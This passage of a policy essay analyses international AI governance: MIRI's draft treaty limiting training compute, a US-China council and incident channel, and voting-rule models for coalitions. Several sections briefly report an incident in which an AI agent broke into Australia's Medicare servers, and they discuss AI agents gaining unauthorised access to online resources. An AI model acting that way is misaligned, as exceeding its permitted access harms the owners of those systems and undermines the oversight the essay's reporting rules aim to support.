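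His argument also applies to the milder market conditions. The EU has delayed enforcement of its AI Act several times, and he expects developers to ask the US government for help whenever a European rule becomes a real burden. He thinks foreign rules work best when officials settle them quietly before politicians notice, and that AI now gets far too much attention for that. He adds that public attempts to constrain the United States from abroad make Americans more hostile to AI safety, and that governments lose interest in advisers who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause.

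Leicht wants middle powers to work on problems they can control. They could strengthen their defences against criminals who use AI, and prepare for foreign AI companies to take much of the income that now goes to local workers. He thinks they might regain some influence over AI development later, but only if they build their own strength first.

He is convincing about the draft treaty, which asks governments to accept large, immediate costs and can succeed only if two nuclear powers give in. But the events of 2026 weaken his claim that work on foreign AI development conflicts with a country's own interests. He wrote before the Medicare breach became public, and an Australian government that wants to know when a foreign company's agent has broken into its servers is pursuing a national interest. Better defences at home would help, but they would not make the company report what it finds in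 its own records.

The size of the demand also matters more than he allows. Washington would probably fight a ban on American models, but it has less reason to fight a three-day reporting rule, especially if several large markets adopted the same rule so that American companies had to follow only one procedure. Such a rule would test whether middle powers can act together on frontier AI before they consider anything as risky as an embargo, though it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

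## A draft treaty that starts with the United States and China

Unlike the middle-power draft, which relies on outsiders to push the United States and China into a treaty, another design starts with those two states and lets others join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. The United States and China have since agreed on something much smaller, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the draft treaty nor this agreement gives other states much say.

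### What every party would have to stop

The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, would exceed the draft's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. People could keep using existing models, but developers could add at most 10^23 operations of training to them. Parties would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because either could help someone build a dangerous model within the limits.

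These rules would affect even countries with no AI industry. Each party would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A university in Nairobi with a larger cluster might therefore have to admit foreign inspectors or move its chips.

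### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and approve short-notice inspections. The Council would also appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, check how owners use them and test models. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

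Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They expect it may later include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, the home of ASML, could fit that description, but Kenya is unlikely to. Adding a seat would require an amendment, which would take effect as soon as the Council members agreed and would bind the other parties without their vote or ratification. Amendments to the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, take effect only if every party accepts them.

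The draft has no article on accession, so it leaves open who would admit a new party and on what terms. The drafters want as many countries as possible to join. They suggest that Taiwan, whose status China disputes, declare that it considers itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The table shows how a state's position would depend on its status.

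| Subject | United States and China | Other parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council decisions | Each has a veto | May join discussions if the Council invites them | No part |
| Regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |
| Buying AI chips | Normally approved | Normally approved | Normally refused |
| Buying machines to make AI chips | Both must agree | Both Council members must agree | Normally refused |
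| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Risk of sanctions or, as a last resort, attack |
| Data from monitoring | Receive everything | May receive summaries of model tests | No right to any |

Other parties would have one permanent seat, in the division that decides which research to restrict, though either Council member could veto the division's changes. These parties would also have to create a domestic agency to enforce the research rules. In a later post, MIRI proposes that richer parties help poorer ones with the costs and that members get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. A hospital network in Ghana might value that access more than a vote, but the draft does not guarantee it.

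Staying out could harm even a state with no interest in superintelligence, because parties would need the technical body's permission to sell it any modern chip, including those in ordinary phones. The draft also lets parties sabotage or bomb facilities working towards superintelligence if milder measures fail, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Either could also block an inspection of its own data centres, while other parties would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours.

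### How the Council would lower a limit

Suppose that training methods keep improving despite the research ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a developer could do with 10^24 operations what used to take 9 × 10^24. To restore the original margin, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23. The change would go through four steps:

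1. *Evidence.* The technical body tests models trained within the limits and receives intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. Any party can contribute here, so a country with a good testing institute could start the process.
2. *Proposal.* The technical body's head proposes a new figure. If waiting would be dangerous, the head can impose it at once for thirty days. Nobody has to consult the other parties first.
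3. *Decision.* The Council must approve the change for it to last beyond the thirty days. Other parties can argue their case only if the Council invites them.
4. *Aftermath.* A party that dislikes the result can ask the technical body for an exemption, for example for a medical model, or recommend an amendment. The Council may refuse either. All parties can attend a review conference, but the Council holds one only every three years.

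If an emergency measure lowered the limit, a Brazilian company with permission for a run of 5 × 10^23 operations might have to stop halfway, and Brazil could not prevent it. If Brazil wanted the lower limit and China did not, China could let the measure lapse. The procedure is fast only when both Council members agree. A third state would therefore have the most influence before anyone proposed a new limit.

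### The dialogue and the incident channel

The actual talks between Washington and Beijing are far less ambitious. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

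In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo proposed a trigger for cases where AI agents gain unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would not meet Triolo's trigger because the server was in Australia, and it was probably too minor to meet Chan's threshold.

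Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Those requirements could help other countries more than the channel itself would. If the United States had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, American officials could have warned Australia weeks before the company did.

The announcement resembles an early step on the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. In the second stage of that path, the two governments open secure channels, brief each other every year on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. But after the September summit, Donald Trump ruled out anything so open. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said of American technology, "I'm not looking to open it up," and added that the United States would not be "putting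 on brakes".

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to create a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was already working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

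The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China, in its account, promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump announced a day later that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what these would contain, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them.

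By late November, the two governments had held talks, but neither appears to have announced that the incident channel was open. They also do not seem to have promised to tell other countries what passes through it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where other governments could ask about the channel.

### Why two states might be enough to begin

The two governments have jurisdiction over most of what a treaty would need to control, including about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate by Abecassis and colleagues. Both also have large intelligence services that could look for hidden data centres without waiting for an international agency to develop that ability.

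Timing is another argument for starting with two countries. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. On those figures, Washington and Beijing could start alone and bring in others during the first two years. If they negotiated with fifty governments first, that time might run out before anyone had stopped.

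The drafters also expect most other countries to join once both powers have, since so many depend on trade with one or the other. This seems likely, but it means that many would join because they could not realistically refuse. Like the middle-power draft, this one also requires the US and Chinese governments to change their minds. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

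### What a two-state core would leave out

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that the two powers have "built a private room for themselves". It warns that they could decide what counts as an incident or a dangerous capability, then present their definitions to everyone else as fact. Triolo's trigger already carries this risk, since it would suit the two governments well but leave Australia uninformed. The article acknowledges that rivalry may limit how far the two collude, but they could still agree to ignore a problem that affects neither.

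Outsiders would also suffer much of the harm if the agreement failed. Either Council member could withdraw with a year's notice, and the draft has no rules for how a Council with one member would work. A departing state is supposed to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but nobody could easily force the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues admit that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

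They mention stronger safeguards that the draft does not include. One is to make chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew the chips' licence. Another is to put important computing facilities in third countries, which could seize the facilities if a party withdrew. Either would give outsiders some power over the two largest members, and a reason to trust that the treaty would last.

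Development could also move to countries outside the treaty. MIRI concedes that a few leading researchers who emigrated to a non-party could greatly advance that country's programme, and that companies there could undercut those that pay for compliance. It mainly proposes to deny chips to non-parties and to forbid people and companies from member states to assist banned research abroad. The chip controls should work fairly well against very large training runs, because old chips wear out and new ones are hard to make. They would do less to stop a small team from finding a more efficient method.

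Those controls would depend heavily on machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. None of the three would start with a seat on the Council, although the treaty could not work without them. That dependence is a better argument for a wider Council than fairness alone, because it should matter even to a government that cares only about enforcement.

### Elected seats, notification and a date for enlargement

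A related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, would give other states far more power. Under the draft's *Article III*, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that all parties elect for two-year terms, with seats spread across regions. The IAEA's Board also mixes guaranteed and elected seats.

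The council first seeks consensus on a lower training limit, but after 24 hours a majority can decide. With all 15 voting, eight elected members could outvote the United States and China together. Every party also votes in a yearly conference that sets policy and adopts the budget, to which all parties contribute. But neither developer state is likely to let states without frontier models overrule it on its most valuable technology. A compromise could give elected members votes on inspections and warnings while the developer states kept a veto over training limits.

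A right to be notified would be easier to grant. *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft would have the agency inform all parties if a declared training run breaks the treaty, whereas the November draft would give data on declared runs only to the United States and China. The 2023 proposal *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would connect all parties through an emergency hotline and hold a review conference at least once a year. The United States and China could adopt a modest version now, without revealing how their models work, by promising to warn any country whose systems an AI agent has entered.

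The Tribune's article urges India to use its market to influence the definitions before the two powers settle them. Other countries with large markets could do the same, but a small state would probably need to act through a group such as the signatories of the Call for Control.

Nobody appears to have proposed a fixed date for enlarging a two-state council. The review conference three years after the treaty takes effect would be a natural time to add seats, because the founders would have had time to test the inspections. The date and the number of new seats would have to be in the original text, because either founder could veto them later.

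## How decision rules change as members are added

Under consensus, each member has a veto, so a coalition of 31 states has 31 vetoes, compared with two in a two-state council. As vetoes are added, a coalition could quickly become unable to decide anything. Political scientists disagree about whether a larger membership weakens agreements. The effect depends largely on which states join and whether they must all accept the same duties.

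### The cost of another veto

Suppose each member of a coalition independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.95. Under consensus, the chance of adoption is 0.95^*n*, where *n* is the number of members. If the rules allow one objection, the proposal also passes when exactly one member refuses, which adds *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n* − 1) to the chance, or about 31.5 percentage points for ten members.

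The group sizes in the table are those of the Network of testing institutes, the October meeting on the Call for Control, and the UN.

| Members | Chance under consensus | Chance if one objection is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 31 | 20% | 54% |
| 193 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

A proposal would have an even chance of passing by consensus if each member were about 93 per cent likely to accept it in a group of ten, 98 per cent in a group of 31 and 99.6 per cent in a group of 193.

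If two of the 31 members accept with a probability of only 0.5, the chance of consensus falls to about 6 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the other 29 alone. The two reluctant members cut the chance to a quarter of what it would be without them. Adding 27 willing members would have the same effect, so which states join can matter more than how many do.

In a coalition on frontier AI, the reluctant pair would probably be the United States and China, because they would give up the most under limits on development. On these figures, adding Kenya lowers the chance of a decision by a twentieth, while adding a developer state halves it, which suggests that states outside the core developers hinder agreement less. Excluding the developer states would make agreement easier, but the remaining members would have no authority over the largest training runs.

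### What the calculation leaves out

States do not decide independently. If each of the 31 members accepted a proposal independently with probability 0.95, the chance of consensus would be 20 per cent. If they instead formed five independent blocs, each voting as a unit and accepting with the same probability, the chance would be 77 per cent.

Governments also rewrite a text until nobody objects. After eleven months of talks, the UN General Assembly adopted its rules for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, although under the model the chance of all 193 states agreeing is about one in 20,000. In practice, a large membership may delay a coalition's decisions and weaken their wording more often than it prevents them.

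*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) describes rewriting as a process in which each member has a limit on how demanding a text it will let through, and the lowest limit in the group decides what can pass. If the most reluctant member's limit is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a more demanding text cannot pass, however many other members would accept it. A newcomer therefore weakens the text only if it is more reluctant than every existing member, but a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant state. If members' limits were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the lowest would average 0.09 in a group of ten and 0.03 in a group of 31.

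In the same model, a member that mildly dislikes a text may stand aside because blocking it would do that member more harm than good. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite research on world trade talks, where equal rights to object concealed the greater bargaining power of the largest members. A small state might have doubts about a text but never veto it, as with India's nuclear waiver.

Letting members rewrite an agreement can also make it harder to enforce. In a two-member version of the model, the members take turns proposing a text, and whatever the proposer gains, the other loses. A member that blocks a text loses 0.5, so one that thinks only of the present will block any demand above that. Suppose instead that both expect a veto to end real cooperation and leave them passing empty texts. If each values the next round at 0.8 of the current one, a member will then accept a demand of up to 0.9.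 But after a veto, the next proposer would do better with a modest text than an empty one, so it has no reason to carry out the threat of empty texts, and the two may settle on demands of 0.5. Limiting which proposals are allowed after a breach can keep the threat credible, which is an argument for agreeing on penalties in advance, as the middle-power draft treaty does.

The last omission is compliance, since an outvoted state may ignore the result. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, start from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision. In the 2003 version of their paper, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. If a coalition outvoted the United States on a training limit, the United States might ignore the limit.

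The evidence from existing organisations is less alarming than the calculation. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, counted the decisions made by 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and found that the number of members had no significant effect. They did not measure how demanding the decisions were, however, so larger organisations may have kept up their output by agreeing on weaker texts.

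### Admitting the most committed states first

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that agreements which start small tend to develop closer cooperation over time. The European Community began with six states partly because some others were unwilling to integrate their economies as far. The two-track proposal for the AI summits follows a similar logic.

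Suppose eleven states want a common deadline for companies to warn foreign governments about serious incidents. State 1 wants one day, State 2 wants two days, and so on up to State 11, which wants eleven. If all of them vote and a simple majority decides, the deadline is six days, which is what the middle state wants. If only the five strictest states form the coalition, the deadline is three days. They can then admit other states as those states become willing to accept three days.

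The rule for later changes matters as much as the order of admission. Suppose the founders admit the other six states before those states' views have changed. Under a simple majority, the eleven members would move the deadline to six days, and starting small would have had no lasting effect. Under a two-thirds rule, a change needs eight votes. A move from three days to four gets eight, from States 4 to 11, but a further move to five gets only seven. The coalition ends up with all eleven states and a four-day deadline, provided the latecomers still want to join on those terms.

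Research on trade gives some support to starting small. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups negotiating a first agreement have more varied preferences, which discourages deep cooperation. They expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition can also grow over time even if few states belong at first.

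However, states left out at the start may join another body instead. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study published shortly before China founded that organisation, contrasts clubs of like-minded states with a body whose only membership requirement is sovereignty. Clubs accept having fewer members in order to stay cohesive. China is betting that many governments will prefer a body that does not judge them.

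### When members' duties can differ

Gilligan (2004), *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that states often don't have to choose between a broad agreement and a deep one. They do have to choose when every member must follow the same policy, as countries with a common currency do. If members' duties can differ, a reluctant state can accept a lighter duty without the others having to do less.

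His numerical example has five states that pollute a shared environment. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit and the fifth, which cares less, would emit two. The first state proposes the terms.

| Agreement | Proposer emits | Each of the next three emits | Reluctant state emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Four states, without the reluctant one | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
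| All five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, yet the next three states cut theirs more than they would without it. They gain from its cut, so the proposer can ask more of them and they will still sign. The proposer cuts slightly less, but total pollution is more than a third lower than under the treaty of four.

There is some historical support for this. In 1947, 23 states, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time, founded the GATT, a world trade agreement. Fear of weakening the agreement did not lead them to exclude protectionist countries. When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of CFCs.

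Gilligan's result depends on the assumption that no treaty can start until every invited state accepts, which favours large agreements. The reluctant state would be better off if the other four made a treaty without it, and it signs only because the model rules that out. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Barrett's model, which lets states leave and still enjoy the benefits, produced a coalition of only three.

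His example also fits some AI duties better than others. Pollution adds up, so a cut by any state helps. With frontier AI, a single training run could produce a dangerous model, and a reluctant state that made its largest run a third smaller might still produce it. A limit on training therefore has to be nearly the same everywhere. Members could more easily vary what they pay, how many staff they lend, which tests they run and which inspections they accept.

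A coalition can therefore be strict about some things and flexible about others. Governments could, for instance, agree on an exact deadline for warnings while leaving joint testing voluntary. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, similarly object to treating depth as a single quantity, because an agreement has several features that make it deeper or shallower, including how specific its obligations are.

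### Qualified majorities and majorities in two groups

Coalitions can use five devices to keep a large membership workable: a qualified majority, majorities in two groups, opt-outs, a technical body, and separate rules for different kinds of decision. The table applies the first four to the 31 states from the earlier example. The United States and China are the two states that accept with a probability of 0.5.

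| Rule | Chance of adoption | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 6% | Any member |
| Two-thirds majority | Almost 100% | Any 11 members |
| Majority among the two developer states and among the other 29 | 25% | Either developer state, or 15 of the others |
| Opt-outs | 100%, with a 25% chance that both developer states take part | Nobody |
| Technical body whose decisions both developer states must approve | 25% | Either developer state |

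Under a two-thirds rule, adding members can even make a popular proposal more likely to pass. If each state has a 0.7 probability of accepting it, the chance of adoption is 65 per cent with ten members, 69 per cent with 31 and 85 per cent with 193. If that probability is 0.6, the chance of adoption falls from 38 per cent with ten members to 25 per cent with 31 and 3 per cent with 193. One or two unusual members matter less in a large group, so the result depends more on what most states want.

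Sommerer and colleagues found that organisations which relied more on majority voting increased their output over the long run. Moving from the lower to the upper quarter of organisations on this measure was associated with a rise of 0.14 in an output index, where 1 means no change from past output. However, a coalition may have a voting rule and still avoid using it. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making across 219 organisations, and linked it to a preference for opacity.

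The developer states would probably resist a two-thirds rule because they could be outvoted. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses this problem for usage rules built into AI chips. A majority could slow down chips or models used mainly by one country, or try to force a leading developer state to share its technology. The paper predicts that each major state would demand enough votes to block changes alone, but adds that outvoting a powerful state could be desirable if power had become too concentrated.

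Requiring a majority in each of two groups, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does with donors and recipients, would meet this objection. Since a majority of two is both, each developer state would keep its veto, but no single outsider would have one. In the example, the other 29 would almost certainly reach a majority, so a proposal's chance of passing would be about 25 per cent, the chance that both developer states accept. Adding a hundred willing outsiders would not lower that chance. Newcomers could not weaken a rule by themselves, which reduces the danger that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom saw in early admission. The two groups could also have different duties, as Gilligan proposes, with developer states accepting inspections and the others providing money or chip controls.

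The difficulty is deciding which states belong in which group. If Britain counted as a third developer state and accepted with a probability of 0.95, the chance of adoption would jump to about 73 per cent, because Britain and either of the other two could outvote the remaining one. The founders would therefore argue about Britain's status mainly because of its effect on the vote, rather than whether Google DeepMind's London office makes Britain a developer state. They would also need a way to reclassify a state whose companies caught up later.

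### Opt-outs

Opt-outs let willing states proceed without persuading everyone. In the example, an average of 28 or 29 of the 31 states would take part, but one or both of the developer states would be missing three times out of four. Opt-outs are therefore safest for work in which every contribution helps, such as translating tests or training staff. They would make a limit on AI training ineffective, because the developer states could opt out of it.

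Letting states opt out without penalty also encourages them to leave the effort to others, as Gilligan's reluctant state would like to do. Limiting some benefits, such as test results, to states that take part could discourage this. Urgent warnings should still go to everyone, since attackers who hack a hospital in a non-member state may use it to get into a member's network.

Negotiating exceptions also takes time. Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms wastes incentives on those that would have complied for less. Separate deals avoid this waste but require many more negotiations. If 31 states settled their terms in pairs, they would need 465 agreements. A short menu would be easier to manage, with each state choosing, for example, to run tests, pay for them or supply specialists. The EU may have found another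 solution as its membership became more varied. Gilligan suggests that it sometimes replaced identical rules with mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's standards. AI testing institutes could likewise accept each other's results without using exactly the same methods.

### Delegation to a technical body

A large coalition could also ask a technical body to decide matters that would otherwise need long negotiations, such as how to test whether a model can write attack software. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes this kind of delegation from majority voting. States delegate because cooperation takes more effort in large and complex organisations, whereas majority voting requires them to give up their vetoes. A coalition can delegate without adopting majority voting, as MIRI's draft treaty does by giving both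 council members a veto over its technical body. Scher and colleagues contrast this arrangement with earlier American and Russian arms treaties, which left verification to the parties.

Delegation on its own was associated with lower output from states' main decision-making bodies in the 30 organisations that Sommerer and colleagues studied. For the International Whaling Commission in 1991, their model predicts that a typical increase in delegation would have reduced the number of resolutions from six to four. They suggest that states may spend time and money monitoring a body with its own aims. The effect was better where outside groups such as scientists and campaigners had extensive access. The figures exclude the technical bodies' own decisions, so they do not show that delegation makes an organisation as a whole less useful.

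In an AI coalition, the wording of the veto could matter more than how much authority members delegate. If both developer states must approve each change to a testing method, the change fails whenever one of them ignores it. If the change takes effect unless one of them objects within thirty days, a government that mildly dislikes it may let it pass. This second rule suits testing methods and lists of known dangers. It would work less well for a lower training limit, because a state that had never agreed to the limit would have more reason to ignore it.

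Delegation also makes Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's problem less serious, since newcomers do not reopen every technical question. Based on Gilligan's argument, the body could also use published criteria to propose what each state should contribute, which would spare the members hundreds of separate negotiations.

### Separate rules for routine work, emergencies and admission

A coalition can combine these devices by matching the rule to the decision. The Antarctic Treaty's members decide by consensus, and van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals made to them since 1991. Members adopted 80 per cent of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38 per cent of proposals for new ones. In a smaller set of proposals with clear outcomes, members adopted 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new arrangements within two meetings, so many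 new proposals were only delayed. Revisions may be easier to adopt because many are routine reviews and members have already accepted the original arrangement.

In 2022, every member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee except China supported special protection for emperor penguins, and China's objection blocked it. Three years later, China still opposed that protection but co-proposed a revised plan for a single penguin colony, which passed. But narrowing a proposal does not always work. Supporters of a marine reserve off East Antarctica reduced it from seven areas to three, and it was still a draft in 2025.

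An AI coalition should put its most important duties in the founding text, even in a modest form, and let members revise them by qualified majority, as the Montreal Protocol allows for its limits. Members could handle routine work, such as updating incident forms or test tasks, under the same rule or leave it to the technical body. New limits on developers would still need the consent of the developer states, at least until those states trusted the other members to vote on them.

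Emergencies need a different rule. A member should be able to warn another that an AI agent has entered its servers without waiting for a vote. Temporary measures are harder to design, because the rule for their expiry determines who has power. In MIRI's draft, either council member can end an emergency limit by letting it lapse. If a limit instead stayed in force until a two-thirds majority removed it, a member that wanted to end it would need allies. Developer states would accept such a rule only for narrow measures, such as a pause in one company's tests after a break-in.

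Admission by consensus becomes harder as a coalition grows. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of approving an applicant, the applicant has a 60 per cent chance of joining a group of ten but only a 21 per cent chance of joining a group of 30. Members could also refuse a state for reasons unrelated to the coalition's purpose, as happened to India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A better rule would set the conditions for admission in the founding text, such as a named contact for incidents and a law that obliges companies to report them. The technical body could check whether an applicant met the conditions, and the state would then join unless two-thirds of the members objected. The members could make the conditions strict, following Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, or let a poor country join with a smaller contribution, following Gilligan. In either case, the coalition would need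 a higher threshold for weakening the common duties than for admitting a new state.
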